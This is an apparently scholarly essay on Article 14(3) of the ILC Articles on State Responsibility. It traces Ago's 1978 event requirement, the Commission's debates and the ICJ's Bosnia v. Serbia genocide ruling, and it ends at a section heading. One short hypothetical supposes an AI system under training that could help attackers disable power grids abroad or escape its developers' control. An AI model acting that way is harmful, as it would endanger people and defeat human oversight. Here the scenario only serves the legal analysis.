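# When a State Breaches a Duty to Prevent: Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility and Unfinished AI Projects

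## What Article 14(3) says and why the date of a breach matters

Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility is a rule of international law about when a State breaches a duty to prevent. Such a duty requires a State to stop a given event from happening, such as an attack on a foreign embassy or pollution that drifts across a border. Under the rule, the State breaches the duty when the event occurs. Lawyers disagree about whether a State commits a wrongful act if it has plainly taken too little care but the event has not happened yet. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, applied the rule to genocide in 2007. But in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court wrote that a State commits a wrongful act if it fails to take due care to prevent significant environmental harm. The disagreement matters for any danger that builds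 up for a long time before it hurts anyone, possibly including the development of advanced AI.

### The Articles and their standing

The UN General Assembly set up the International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts, in 1947 to encourage the development and codification of international law. State responsibility was one of its longest projects, running from 1954 to 2001 (ILC, *State responsibility*, 2015). The Commission finished with 59 articles and an explanation of each. The ILC's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001) remains the standard guide to their meaning.

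The Articles are not a treaty. In December 2001 the United Nations General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, but left open whether to adopt them in a firmer form. States have argued about that ever since. The Assembly's legal committee debated it again in October and November 2025. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, several delegations wanted a convention, while others feared that negotiations would upset a carefully balanced text. In *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, Thornton (2025), speaking for the United States, said the Articles offer "useful guidance" and noted that views on the next step still differed. The question is due to come up again in 2028.

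Any legal force the Articles have therefore comes mainly from custom, meaning rules that bind States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. The International Court of Justice wrote in 2025 that the Articles reflect custom "in many respects". This strongly endorses the text as a whole, but the Court did not rule on each paragraph, and some delegations in the 2025 debate pointed out that courts cite certain provisions much less than others. Anyone who relies on Article 14(3) against a State needs some further reason to think that this paragraph is custom too.

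### What makes an act wrongful

Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its basic structure, insisted on separating primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules contain States' obligations, such as the duty to protect foreign embassies. Secondary rules determine whose conduct counts as the State's, when a breach of those obligations exists, how long it lasts and what the State owes afterwards. Article 14(3) is a secondary rule, so it creates no duty to prevent. A State that accuses another of failing to prevent an event must first find that duty in a treaty or in custom.

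Under Article 2, a State commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct includes failing to act. The International Law Commission cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other States, even though someone else had laid the mines.

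The same reasoning applies to private companies. A company's acts are not normally those of the State in which it operates, but the State may have a duty to regulate the company, and a failure to do so is the State's own omission. In 2025 the International Court of Justice reasoned this way about private emitters of greenhouse gases, saying that a claimant needs to attribute to the State only its failure to regulate with due diligence, not the emissions themselves.

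Damage is not a third element. If a treaty requires its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that fails to enact it is in breach, and the other parties need not show any loss. The International Law Commission accepted that a particular primary rule may make harm a condition of breach, but denied that there is a general requirement of harm. The ICJ said much the same in its climate opinion, where it treated the causation of damage as relevant only to reparation.

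Damage is also different from the event in Article 14(3), although the two often occur together. If a crowd storms an embassy, the storming is the event the host State had to prevent, and broken windows and injured staff are damage. The event has occurred even if the crowd finds the building empty and leaves without touching anything. The idea that a duty to prevent is breached only if the event occurs is therefore consistent with the rule that responsibility does not require damage.

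### Conduct, result and due diligence

A courier who promises that a parcel will arrive by Friday takes on an obligation of result. If it arrives on Saturday, he has broken the promise, however hard he tried. A doctor normally has an obligation of conduct, which means she must treat the patient competently. She does not breach that obligation merely because the patient dies.

The International Law Commission illustrated the distinction with two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In a 1988 case about a demonstration in Austria, the court held that States cannot guarantee that lawful demonstrations will proceed peacefully but must take reasonable measures to that end, which is an obligation of conduct. *Colozza v. Italy* (1985) concerned a man who received a six-year sentence at a trial of which he had no actual notice and had no chance to contest the conviction afterwards. The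 court looked for a result, a fair hearing, but it also examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective, which seems much like an inquiry into conduct. The Commission concluded that the distinction can help to determine when a breach occurs but has no specific consequences of its own under the Articles.

Due diligence is the standard by which lawyers judge compliance with an obligation of conduct. It works like the care the law expects of a driver, who may go faster on a dry, empty road than past a school in fog. In a resolution on the environment beyond national borders, the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, said that due diligence requires States to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with adequate vigilance and supervise public and private operators. How much States must do depends partly on the probability and degree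 of the risk, and may change over time.

A duty to prevent is usually an obligation of conduct aimed at preventing a particular event. A lifeguard, for example, must try to stop swimmers from drowning. The best-known general version for States is in a separate set of ILC articles from 2001, on hazardous activities that may harm other countries. According to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), these articles require the State where the activity takes place to use its best efforts to minimise the risk of significant cross-border harm, but not to guarantee that none will occur.

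Lawyers often conflate the duty to prevent with the standard of due diligence. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, urged other members of the ILC to separate them, treating prevention as the primary rule and due diligence as the measure of whether a State has complied. The Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and Oyarzábal agreed with its rapporteur that it was too early to say definitively whether due diligence belongs among the primary or the secondary rules. This uncertainty is relevant here because Article 14(3) is a secondary rule that applies to duties of prevention.

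### The three paragraphs of Article 14

Article 14 determines when a breach happens and how long it lasts. Paragraph 1 covers completed acts, for which the breach occurs "at the moment when the act is performed, even if its effects continue". If a government takes over a factory by legal process, the act is complete on the day ownership passes, although the former owner may feel the loss for decades. Similarly, the suffering that torture leaves behind affects how much the State owes but does not prolong the breach.

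Under paragraph 2, a breach by a continuing act lasts for as long as the act goes on and still conflicts with the obligation. The International Law Commission gives as examples the unlawful detention of a foreign official, the occupation of embassy premises and the stationing of troops in another country without its consent. Whether an act is completed or continuing depends partly on the primary rule. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, for example, treats a forced disappearance as continuing until someone accounts for the missing person, even though it might look like a single act of abduction.

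Under paragraph 3, the breach of a duty to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs" and "extends over the ...". Suppose a government withdraws the guards from a foreign embassy on 1 March, despite clear threats. A crowd occupies the building on 1 May and leaves on 1 June. On the plain wording, the breach of the duty to prevent the occupation runs from 1 May to 1 June. It does not include March and April, although the government was already neglecting the embassy then.

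The International Law Commission wrote in paragraph 14 of its commentary on the article that lawyers usually understand duties of prevention as "best efforts obligations". A State must take all reasonable or necessary measures, but it does not guarantee that the event will never occur, so the event alone cannot prove a breach. If the government in the example had doubled the guard and a determined crowd had broken in anyway, the occupation would have occurred without a breach.

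The commentary then addresses how long a breach lasts, with the Trail Smelter arbitration as its main example. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged land in Washington State, and a tribunal decided the resulting dispute between the United States and Canada in awards of 1938 and 1941. In the Commission's reading, the breach of the duty to prevent cross-border air pollution continued for as long as the smelter emitted the pollution, and failing to suppress such pollution may make the breach progressively worse. The example is good evidence that a breach of a duty to prevent can continue, but much weaker evidence about when one begins, because the smelter was already polluting and nobody had to decide whether Canada would have been in breach if its supervision had been lax but there had been no fumes.

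Some breaches cannot continue in this way. The Commission gave the example of a State that must prevent the publication of certain information. Once the information is published, the duty may have lost its purpose, leaving the State nothing to prevent. The breach then ends almost as soon as it begins, even though its consequences may be permanent. A continuing breach also ends if the obligation ends. The closing words of paragraph 3, about the event remaining out of conformity with the obligation, are meant to cover both situations.

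None of this explains why a duty of effort should be breached only when an event occurs. A lifeguard who sleeps through the afternoon has stopped making any effort, even if by luck nobody gets into difficulty. One can say that he broke his duty when he fell asleep, or that he would have broken it only if someone had drowned. The ILC debated the point in 1978 and decided that the event must occur. But its 2001 commentary on Article 2 says that some obligations are breached "forthwith upon a failure to act" while others require a further event, and that only the content of the particular obligation can show which is which. That fits poorly with a general rule about duties to prevent. The commentary on Article 14 also distinguishes a wrongful act from mere preparation for one, which raises a similar problem about when a breach begins.

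### What depends on the date

A State becomes responsible when it breaches a duty. In a 1938 case about phosphates in Morocco, the ICJ's predecessor held that a wrongful act establishes responsibility "immediately as between the two States". The duty to prevent binds the State before any breach, and its neighbours may remind it of the duty and protest, but they do not yet have a completed wrong on which to base a claim of responsibility.

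The date also determines which law applies. Under Article 13, a State breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. The International Law Commission recalls a nineteenth-century dispute over British officials who had seized American slave ships and freed the people on board. The umpire found Britain responsible only for the earlier seizures, which took place when the slave trade was still lawful. A court's jurisdiction can also depend on the date of the breach. In a Greek case, the authorities had seized land about eight years before Greece accepted the competence of the European Court of Human Rights, and the court could hear the claim only because the breach was continuing.

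A State must stop a continuing wrongful act if the obligation is still in force. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that this duty of cessation applies whether or not the act has caused harm, and that it may require a State to revoke the laws or administrative measures that constitute the wrongful act. Cessation is probably the most valuable consequence of a breach when a danger is still growing, because the State can correct its lack of care before anyone is harmed. If the breach occurs only when the event does, the duty of cessation arises too late to prevent that harm.

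An early date of breach matters less for reparation, which compensates for injury, because there is usually little injury before the event. Once the event has happened, though, a State can owe a large amount even if it was not mainly to blame. Crawford, in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, illustrates this with the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Militant students took the hostages on their own initiative, and the Iranian authorities failed to protect the building. International tribunals do not generally reduce what a State owes just because someone else's conduct contributed to the same loss.

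A mistake about the date of a breach is most dangerous when a State takes countermeasures. A countermeasure is an ordinarily unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty partner's landing rights, that a State takes to make another State end or repair a wrong. Article 22 excuses it only if the target State has committed an internationally wrongful act, and further conditions apply. A State that acts before there is a breach lacks this excuse, so its own act is unlawful.

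### The AI question

Suppose a company is training a very capable AI system on a State's territory. The company's engineers have warned the government that the system could help attackers disable power grids abroad or could escape its developers' control. The government has the power to inspect or halt the project but has done neither, and no harm has occurred yet. Suppose too that the State has a duty to prevent such harm. If the State breaches that duty only when the harmful event occurs, other States cannot yet hold it responsible for a breach. If it breaches the duty as soon as it fails to take the required care, it is already in breach, and other States may demand that it act.

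## The view that nothing is breached until the event happens

Roberto Ago would have said that the State in this example has not yet breached its duty to prevent the harm, however careless it has been. Ago was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on State responsibility, the member who drafts the texts that the others debate. In 1978 he proposed a rule that a State cannot breach a duty to prevent an event unless the event happens. Article 14(3) grew out of this event requirement, although the Commission later cut most of what he wrote.

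### Ago's two conditions

Ago set out the rule in his seventh report, which the International Law Commission (1978) published in its yearbook. He had in mind duties whose specific purpose is to prevent events that would harm foreign States, their representatives or their nationals. Sometimes State organs cause such an event themselves, as when an air force aims carelessly at a military target and destroys a hospital. More often the State lets it happen, as when a mob massacres foreigners or a crowd attacks an embassy that the police have left unguarded.

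Ago argued that a State breaches a duty of this kind only if the event has occurred and the State's lack of vigilance made it possible. In his view, a State commits no breach if an attack succeeds despite a competent guard, or if the police leave an embassy unguarded for a year and nobody attacks it. His draft Article 23 provided that there is no breach unless, "following a lack of prevention on the part of the State", the event occurs.

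The word "following" stood for a causal test, under which the State was in breach only if the event would not have happened without its conduct. If the attackers were so strong that they would certainly have taken the embassy whatever the police did, Ago would not have held the host State in breach, even if it had posted no guards.

The Commission had already accepted much of this reasoning. When it defined an internationally wrongful act in 1973, it considered whether some such acts require an outside event as well as attributable conduct and a breach. It decided that the event is not an additional element, because a negligent State does not breach the obligation until the event happens. Two years later the Commission likened the event to a catalyst, which acts from outside on conduct that is already there. As this comparison shows, the rule is odd because an outside event can make unchanged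 conduct unlawful. In the earlier example of an embassy whose guards the government withdraws on 1 March, the government may behave in exactly the same way on 30 April and 1 May, but its conduct becomes unlawful only on 1 May, when the crowd arrives.

### The evidence from governments

Ago looked for support in the replies that governments sent to the League of Nations before its 1930 conference at The Hague on codifying international law. He admitted that the League had not directly asked whether a State can breach a duty to prevent an event before the event happens. But it had asked when a State may be liable for harm that private persons do to foreigners, and had listed the authorities' failure to prevent crime as a possible ground. Ago reasoned that the drafters of this question took it for granted that a private person must have done something, and no government objected.

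Another question, which did not mention private persons, was whether a State becomes responsible simply by failing to exercise due diligence in protecting individuals. Austria replied that the State would be responsible only if a private person had first injured a foreigner. The drafting committee then proposed a rule about "damage suffered" by foreigners because of a lack of diligence, but the conference never settled the point.

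This evidence is weaker than Ago suggested. He thought it "beyond doubt" that the governments shared his view, but Austria was the only one he could quote on the issue. The questionnaire was about who should pay for damage to foreigners, so its drafters would have assumed that some damage had occurred. Austria's answer also required an injury, whereas Ago required only an event. Within weeks he told the Commission that a State may be responsible for an attack in which nobody is hurt.

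Ago also relied on how States complain. They had often accused each other of failing to protect diplomatic missions, for example after attacks on the Romanian legation in Berne in 1955, the United States embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, and the Soviet embassy in Beijing in 1966. These complaints were based on the attacks themselves. Ago knew of no State that had alleged a breach for the host's negligence alone, and of no international tribunal that had found one, even in passing. A government might write to its host before any attack to say that too few police seemed to be guarding its mission, but he did not regard such a letter as an allegation of a wrongful act.

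Ago recognised that this silence may have other causes. A State gains little by suing over a breach that has had no serious consequences, and a lawsuit is far too slow to deal with a danger. He answered that diplomatic exchanges follow the same pattern. That meets the objection about delay, but it doesn't explain why governments stayed silent. An ambassador who fears an attack wants more police at the gate, and accusing the host of illegality may be a poor way to get them. The pattern would be evidence of custom only if governments had held back because they believed that no breach existed. Ago's examples cannot show this, because an attack took place in all of them.

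### The reasons of principle

The event requirement is easier to defend on principle, partly because it offers certainty. A court can usually establish the day on which a crowd stormed an embassy. It is much harder to establish when the guard became too small, because ten officers may be enough in January and too few in March, when the threats have grown, even though the government has changed nothing. In his closing speech on 12 May 1978, Ago noted that people had often suggested that a State might breach a duty before the required result became impossible to achieve, and he wanted a precise rule on the matter (International Law Commission, 1978). Paul Reuter, the French member and Ago's most persistent critic, conceded part of this. He said that with duties of due diligence, one often has to wait for the situation that the State should have prevented in order to know exactly what the duty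 entailed.

The rule also gives a State time to correct itself. Ago took the case of a State that has promised not to expropriate foreigners without compensation and then enacts a law that allows its officials to do so. He thought that the State breaches its promise only when officials apply the law. Until then, other governments can point out where the law may lead, and the State can repeal it without having breached its promise. A State could also correct itself under the opposite rule. If its neglect were already a breach, it would have to stop, as it must stop any continuing wrongful act. The event requirement adds protection from claims and countermeasures while the State decides what to do.

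Most dangers come to nothing, and if a State had to answer for each of them, its neighbours could bring claims about its policing, dams and factories over harm that never happened. Weaker States have particular reason to fear this. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978), the Peruvian member, Calle y Calle, recalled a "claims industry" in Latin America, in which claimants treated the slightest harm to a foreigner as a catastrophe and weak countries had to pay. He was complaining about harm that the host States could hardly have avoided, and he wanted Article 23 to say that a State need only take reasonable measures. Ago preferred to leave the standard of care to each primary rule. But the same history is also a reason to require an actual event, such as an attack, before anyone may bring a claim. Since there is little to compensate before an event,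 the more serious worry is that other States will interfere.

### Reuter's objections

Reuter suspected that Ago had brought damage back into the law of responsibility after the International Law Commission had agreed to leave it out. On 10 May he asked the Commission to imagine an ambassador whom the host State has failed to protect and who escapes an attempt on his life by his own efforts. He asked whether the absence of damage meant that the State was not responsible. He also asked whether, if a State has not taken the necessary precautions against pollution, everyone must wait for the disaster before saying that it is responsible.

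Ago answered the next day by distinguishing the event from the damage (International Law Commission, *Summary record of the 1477th meeting*, 1978). The host State had to prevent the attack, not merely the injury, so it was responsible even though the ambassador was unhurt.

This resolves the example of the ambassador, but it also makes much depend on what counts as the event. Stephen Schwebel, the American member, pointed out on 12 May that if a State must prevent even attempts to harass an embassy, a failed attempt is enough for a breach. Ago agreed that an attempt could be the event, but warned against defining the content of primary rules. The earlier the event is placed, the less has to happen before a State is in breach. If a treaty obliged a State to prevent a hostile crowd from assembling at all, the State could be in breach before anyone threw a stone.

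Pollution was a harder case for Ago. He distinguished between duties to take measures against pollution, such as passing regulations, and duties to prevent a particular discharge, and said that Article 23 did not cover duties to take measures. But an example he gave on 12 May blurs the distinction. In the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas, States promised to take measures against pollution of the sea by dumped radioactive waste. Ago told the International Law Commission that the event here is the pollution, not the dumping, so nobody can blame a State for having done nothing as long as the sea stays clean. This is a surprising way to read a promise to take measures, and it comes very close to the outcome that Reuter had found unacceptable, since a container of waste may lie on the seabed for years before it leaks.

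Reuter proposed that when nobody can calculate a risk in advance, only the damage reveals it, so the duty to prevent it does not become apparent until then. But when a State can define the risk precisely beforehand, he said, it should take precautions in proportion to that risk, and its failure to take them is itself the breach. Two days later he asked why anyone should wait if a State had taken absolutely no measures.

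Ago replied that some duties of due diligence are duties of conduct, which a State may breach simply by failing to be diligent, whereas Article 23 dealt with a duty to take care that an event does not occur. This is a large concession, because it exempts a whole group of diligence duties from the event requirement. Ago also gave no reason why a State that can see a precise danger and does nothing about it should fall under his rule instead of Reuter's.

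Willem Riphagen, the Dutch member of the International Law Commission, thought that Article 23 posed no problems because it was tautological. Schwebel called it a truism, though a sound one. If a State's only duty is to see that an event does not happen, it has not breached that duty unless the event happens. Ago objected that a rule is not tautological just because it is clear. But if Riphagen was right, no one can use the rule to determine whether a particular treaty contains a duty of that kind or a duty to take precautions. Frank Njenga, of Kenya, had told the Commission that host States have a duty to protect embassies and breach it when they fail to protect them. Yet the text he proposed required both a lack of prevention and the event.

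### A separate kind of duty?

Nikolai Ushakov, the Soviet member, doubted that duties to prevent an event were a separate class. The International Law Commission had so far recognised duties of conduct and duties of result, and he could not conceive of a duty that was neither. Ago's favourite example came from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which obliges the host State to take "all appropriate steps" to protect an embassy. Ushakov considered this an ordinary duty of result. He told the Commission that nobody could list all the events a host State ought to prevent, and that every legal duty is meant to prevent some events or bring about others.

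Robert Quentin-Baxter, of New Zealand, feared that the article would separate omissions from acts, which the rest of the draft treated together. He noted that in the Corfu Channel case, Albania's fault lay more in failing to give notice of the danger than in failing to prevent the loss of life, which was hard to describe as a breach of a duty to prevent an event. He thought that Article 21, the general article on duties of result, already covered the subject. By 12 May he wanted the text to refer to a duty to take precautions. Ago rejected this because mentioning precautions might suggest that a State could be in breach before the event.

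Ago's case for a separate article depended on an unusual distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result. In ordinary legal usage, a duty to prevent is normally one of conduct, because the State promises only to try. Ago instead classified duties by whether the State may choose its means. In his sense, a treaty requiring twenty policemen at the embassy gate would impose a duty of conduct, while one requiring the host State to keep attackers out by whatever means it chose would impose a duty of result.

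Once Ago had classed prevention as a duty of result, the event requirement followed almost automatically, because a State has not failed to achieve a result while that result still holds. He did not turn prevention into a guarantee, because he kept the condition that the State must have been negligent. The duty therefore combined elements of conduct and result. Sucharitkul, of Thailand, described it as not exclusively one or the other, although he favoured classing it as a duty of result.

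### From Article 23 to Article 14(3)

On 12 May, Sir Francis Vallat, the British member of the International Law Commission, proposed replacing "unless" with "until" in Article 23, which denied that there was a breach unless the event occurred. "Unless" makes the event a condition of the breach, while "until" draws attention to its date. Ago told the Commission that one must establish that a breach exists before asking when it occurred.

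The International Law Commission followed Ago and adopted two articles on 6 July 1978, both contained in its *Summary record of the 1513th meeting* (1978). Under Article 23, a State that must prevent a given event by means of its own choice breaches the duty "only if, by the conduct adopted, the State does not achieve that result". Under Article 26, the breach occurs when the event begins and lasts as long as the event does. The adopted text omitted Ago's phrase about a lack of prevention. Schwebel, who chaired the drafting committee, explained that some members had feared a rule that would make States responsible whenever the event happened, whatever they had done to stop it. Ushakov objected to Article 26, arguing that a breach might also occur during the event or even afterwards, but he agreed to leave the point for the second reading.

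The International Law Commission reached these articles on second reading in 1999, when James Crawford was special rapporteur. In his second report he criticised Article 23 together with Articles 20 and 21, the general articles on duties of conduct and result, and offered a simplified text in square brackets in case the Commission wanted to keep them. One of his criticisms was that Ago had reversed the familiar distinction between conduct and result. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999), Bruno Simma, the German member, remarked that this had gone unnoticed for many years. Constantin Economides, of Greece, said that some duties of prevention are duties of conduct. He added that many States wrongly believed that duties of conduct never give rise to responsibility, when a failure of due diligence could do so.

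Crawford summed up a week later, in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999). Courts had never cited the three articles. The French government thought they classified primary rules and so did not belong in the text, and Crawford thought them far too elaborate. The rapporteur on the Commission's parallel project about cross-border harm had warned that, after its work on that subject, the Commission could not turn duties of prevention into duties of result. Crawford reported the general view that most duties of prevention are duties of means, his preferred name for duties of conduct in the ordinary sense, and that treating them all as one type would mix primary rules with secondary ones.

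Ago's main argument no longer works after this change. A State that promised only an effort and makes none has already broken its promise, so the view that there is no breach until the event happens would need another justification.

The International Law Commission nearly dropped the rule about timing as well. Robert Rosenstock, the American member, doubted that the Commission needed any rules on when a breach begins and how long it continues, and asked whether it was producing a sophisticated variation on "it ain't over till it's over". Economides thought that the ordinary rule on continuing breaches already covered duties to prevent. Crawford said that a separate paragraph was useful because a breach may continue through its result after the State's own act is over. He did not mention the event requirement, and he would not have objected to deleting the paragraph.

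Enrique Candioti, who chaired the drafting committee, presented the outcome on 19 July. The committee had deleted Article 23 and kept a sentence on timing as Article 24(3), which became Article 14(3) in the final text of 2001. His explanation, in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), is hard to follow. He reported the view that Article 23 was confusing and that the obligation of prevention was "a form of obligation of result", which is hard to reconcile with Crawford's summary of two months earlier. He said that the sentence on timing dealt with the beginning and duration of a breach, and a little later that it addressed only continuing breaches. The committee had also removed the reference to the start of the breach from the neighbouring rule on continuing acts, because it is difficult to say in the abstract when a wrongful act begins, but kept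 it in the rule on prevention.

There is therefore some support for the idea that draft Article 23 set a condition for breach and Article 14(3) merely sets its timing. The words "only if" in Article 23 were dropped. Article 14(3) is part of an article about how breaches extend in time, and it presupposes that there is a breach. The general rule for deciding whether there is one is now in Article 12, under which a State breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, as when it is required to make an effort and makes none.

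Yet a rule about when something happens can also set a condition for it. If a contract says that ownership passes when the buyer pays, a buyer who has not paid does not own the goods, even though the clause doesn't say "only if". Likewise, if a State breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs, it has not breached the duty before then. The International Court of Justice read Article 14(3) this way in 2007. The Commission's reason for deleting Article 23 was not a change of mind about whether carelessness alone is a breach. Crawford's summary of the objections concerns classification and excessive detail, and only Economides's remark on due diligence points towards a breach before the event.

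The deletion removed the wording that treated prevention as a result. Article 14(3) still dates the breach of a duty "to prevent a given event", but the Articles no longer give courts a way to recognise such a duty. If a treaty obliges a State to take precautions, Article 14(3) may not apply to that obligation. Ago's own concession to Reuter then matters, because the State may be in breach simply for lack of diligence.

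## Bosnia v. Serbia: the rule applied to genocide

The event requirement received its most important support in February 2007, when the International Court of Justice decided a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought fourteen years earlier. Bosnia claimed, among other things, that the government in Belgrade had failed to prevent genocide during the Bosnian war. The Court agreed and quoted Article 14(3) as "a general rule of the law of State responsibility". It held that a State breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. But it also held that the duty is one of conduct, and that a State must begin to act as soon as it learns of a serious risk. It is not obvious that these three holdings are consistent.

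### Srebrenica and the claims against Serbia

Srebrenica is a small town in eastern Bosnia, near the Serbian border. The UN Security Council declared it a safe area in 1993, and the Bosnian Serb army took it on 11 July 1995. The army's soldiers, commanded by General Ratko Mladić, then killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys, most of them between 13 and 16 July. The International Court of Justice found that this was genocide, because the killers intended to destroy a protected group at least in part. It also examined killings in many other places, including Sarajevo, Prijedor and Brčko, but did not find that intent there.

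The defendant was the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, a union of Serbia and Montenegro. Montenegro became independent in 2006, leaving Serbia as the only defendant.

Bosnia's gravest accusation was that Serbia had itself committed genocide. The International Court of Justice rejected this by thirteen votes to two, because Mladić's soldiers were not organs of the Yugoslav state and had not acted on its instructions or under its effective control. The Court also decided, by eleven votes to four, that Serbia was not an accomplice. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serbs extensive political, military and financial help, and the Court had little doubt that the killers used some of it. But an accomplice must at least know what the killers intend. The Bosnian Serb leaders decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before they did so, and Bosnia could not prove that anyone had told Serbia in time.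 The Court did find, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide.

### The standard of care

The duty comes from Article I of the Genocide Convention of 1948, in which States undertake to prevent and punish genocide. The International Court of Justice treated prevention as a separate obligation, although most of the later articles are about punishment and the word "prevent" could be read as little more than an introduction to them. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that the Court also inferred from this obligation that States must not commit genocide themselves, since it would be paradoxical to make them prevent a crime that they were free to commit.

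In paragraphs 428 and 429, the International Court of Justice limited its decision to the duty to prevent genocide. Treaties on torture, terrorist bombings and attacks on diplomats also require States to prevent certain acts, but what each duty requires depends on the treaty's wording, and the Court did not set a standard for all of them. Nor did it decide whether States have a general duty to prevent other people from violating basic norms. It reserved the right to refer to wider rules, however, and two paragraphs later it referred to Article 14(3). Its account of the care a State must take therefore applies only to genocide, but it described the rule on when a breach occurs as general.

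Under paragraph 430, a State must "employ all means reasonably available" to it to prevent genocide, but it need not succeed. It is responsible if it "manifestly failed" to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. The word "manifestly" leaves governments some room to judge which measures to take.

How much a State must do depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people who may commit genocide. That capacity depends partly on the State's distance from them and the strength of its political and other links with them. A government that arms and pays a militia must do far more than one on another continent that barely knows the militia's leaders. Each State must also act within international law, so the duty to prevent genocide does not by itself permit a State to invade.

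This duty depends on a State's influence and extends beyond its borders. In *Questioning the Coherence of an Extraterritorial Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, Glanville (2021) considers such obligations better established than people commonly recognise, but "troublingly incoherent".

At the end of paragraph 430, the Court held that a State cannot escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court added that this is hard to prove in any case, and that several States acting together might have achieved what one could not.

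### The two dates in paragraph 431

In paragraph 431, the International Court of Justice held that a State can be responsible for breaching the duty to prevent genocide "only if genocide was actually committed", and that the breach occurs when the prohibited act begins. The Court quoted Article 14(3) in support, but cited no State practice or earlier judgment to show that that provision was already law.

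The Court added that States may not wait for the killing to start, because the point of the duty is to stop it. The duty to act arises "at the instant that the State learns of, or should normally have learned of" a serious risk of genocide. From then on, a State with means likely to deter the suspected perpetrators must use them as far as the circumstances permit.

In the Srebrenica case, only a few days separated the two dates. The Court thought that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the risk once Mladić's army had decided to occupy the town, which fell on 11 July. The mass killing began in earnest on 13 July. Belgrade was therefore under a duty to act for at least two days before its inaction became a breach.

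The Court saw no contradiction in this, since an obligation normally exists before anyone breaks it. A tenant whose rent is due on the last day of the month is bound by the lease all month, but isn't in arrears on the tenth. Similarly, a serious risk of genocide triggers the duty, but the State breaches it only when genocide begins.

The comparison works only up to a point, because the tenant has nothing to do on the tenth, whereas the State must already be using its influence. If the State does nothing, it is failing to do what the Court says it must do at that moment, which would ordinarily be a breach.

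The Court accepted the consequence of its rule. Suppose a government has good reason to fear that a militia commander in its pay will exterminate a minority, and it does nothing. The commander dies in a car crash before giving an order or agreeing on a plan with anyone. The government had a duty to act and ignored it, but on the Court's view it has not violated the duty to prevent genocide, because the event that "must occur for there to be a violation" did not occur.

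The details of the commander's plan matter because paragraph 431 is loosely worded. Its first sentence requires genocide itself, but later sentences also allow for the other acts that Article III of the Convention prohibits, including conspiracy and attempt. If a conspiracy is enough, the event may occur weeks before anyone is killed, and the State's breach would begin then.

### What Belgrade knew

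In paragraph 432, the Court explains how Serbia could be cleared of complicity and still be responsible for a failure to prevent. An accomplice gives active help and knows that genocide is coming, whereas a State can fail to prevent genocide by doing nothing, if it knew, or should have known, of a serious danger. The Court then applied this lower threshold only to Belgrade's conduct towards Srebrenica, since it had found no genocide anywhere else.

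The International Court of Justice first considered Belgrade's influence over the Bosnian Serbs. No other party to the Convention had comparable links with them. These links were somewhat weaker in July 1995 than earlier in the war, but still very close. In April 1993 the Court had also ordered Belgrade to ensure that armed groups under its control or influence did not commit genocide, and it had repeated the order that September.

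The evidence of what Belgrade knew is less clear. On 14 July 1995 Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, visited Belgrade, told President Slobodan Milošević that he was seriously concerned about the people of Srebrenica, and pressed for access for the UN refugee agency and the Red Cross. The killing was already under way, so the visit is little evidence of what Belgrade knew beforehand, but it does show that Belgrade received a further warning while there were still people to save.

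The other main evidence came from Wesley Clark, an American general who met Milošević during the peace negotiations later that year. Clark testified that he had asked Milošević how he could have allowed Mladić to kill all those people. According to Clark, Milošević answered, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied having said it.

If he did say it, the remark implies that he knew of the danger, which is how the Court used it, but also that he had made some attempt to restrain Mladić, which helps Serbia. Yet in paragraph 438 the Court concluded that Serbia had not shown that it took "any initiative" to prevent what happened. The Court did not reconcile this conclusion with the remark. In any case, a private warning would have been a small part of what Belgrade could do, given how much the Bosnian Serbs depended on its support.

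Serbia claimed that it had been powerless. The Court replied that this "hardly tallies" with Serbia's known influence. To establish a breach, it was enough that Serbia had the means to try to prevent the genocide and manifestly refrained from using them.

### Where the Court parted from Ago

Ago had set two conditions for a breach: the event must occur, and the State's lack of vigilance must have made it possible. The Court kept only the first. Under Ago's test, Serbia would have had a good defence if Mladić would have ignored any amount of pressure, but under paragraph 430 of the judgment that is no defence.

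The change is sound because it keeps States from escaping responsibility for killings they could have prevented together. Suppose five States could each cut off part of a militia's money, and the militia could survive losing any one part but not all five. If each State could plead that its own embargo would have been useless, none would be responsible.

The change also removes much of the reason for waiting for the event before finding a breach. Ago thought the event mattered because it resulted from the State's carelessness. Under the Court's rule, there is no breach until somebody else commits the crime, even if the State's carelessness had no effect on it.

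When several States have influence, this means that whether one State is in breach can depend on whether another succeeds. Suppose two States do nothing about a militia, while a third persuades its leaders to call off a massacre. The two idle States have breached nothing, because the massacre did not happen. If the third State had tried and failed, both would be responsible, even if they could prove that they would have failed too. The Court dropped the causal test so that States could not excuse themselves by pointing to one another. The event requirement partly restores that excuse, since a State that leaves prevention to others commits no breach as long as they succeed.

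### Why Serbia paid no compensation

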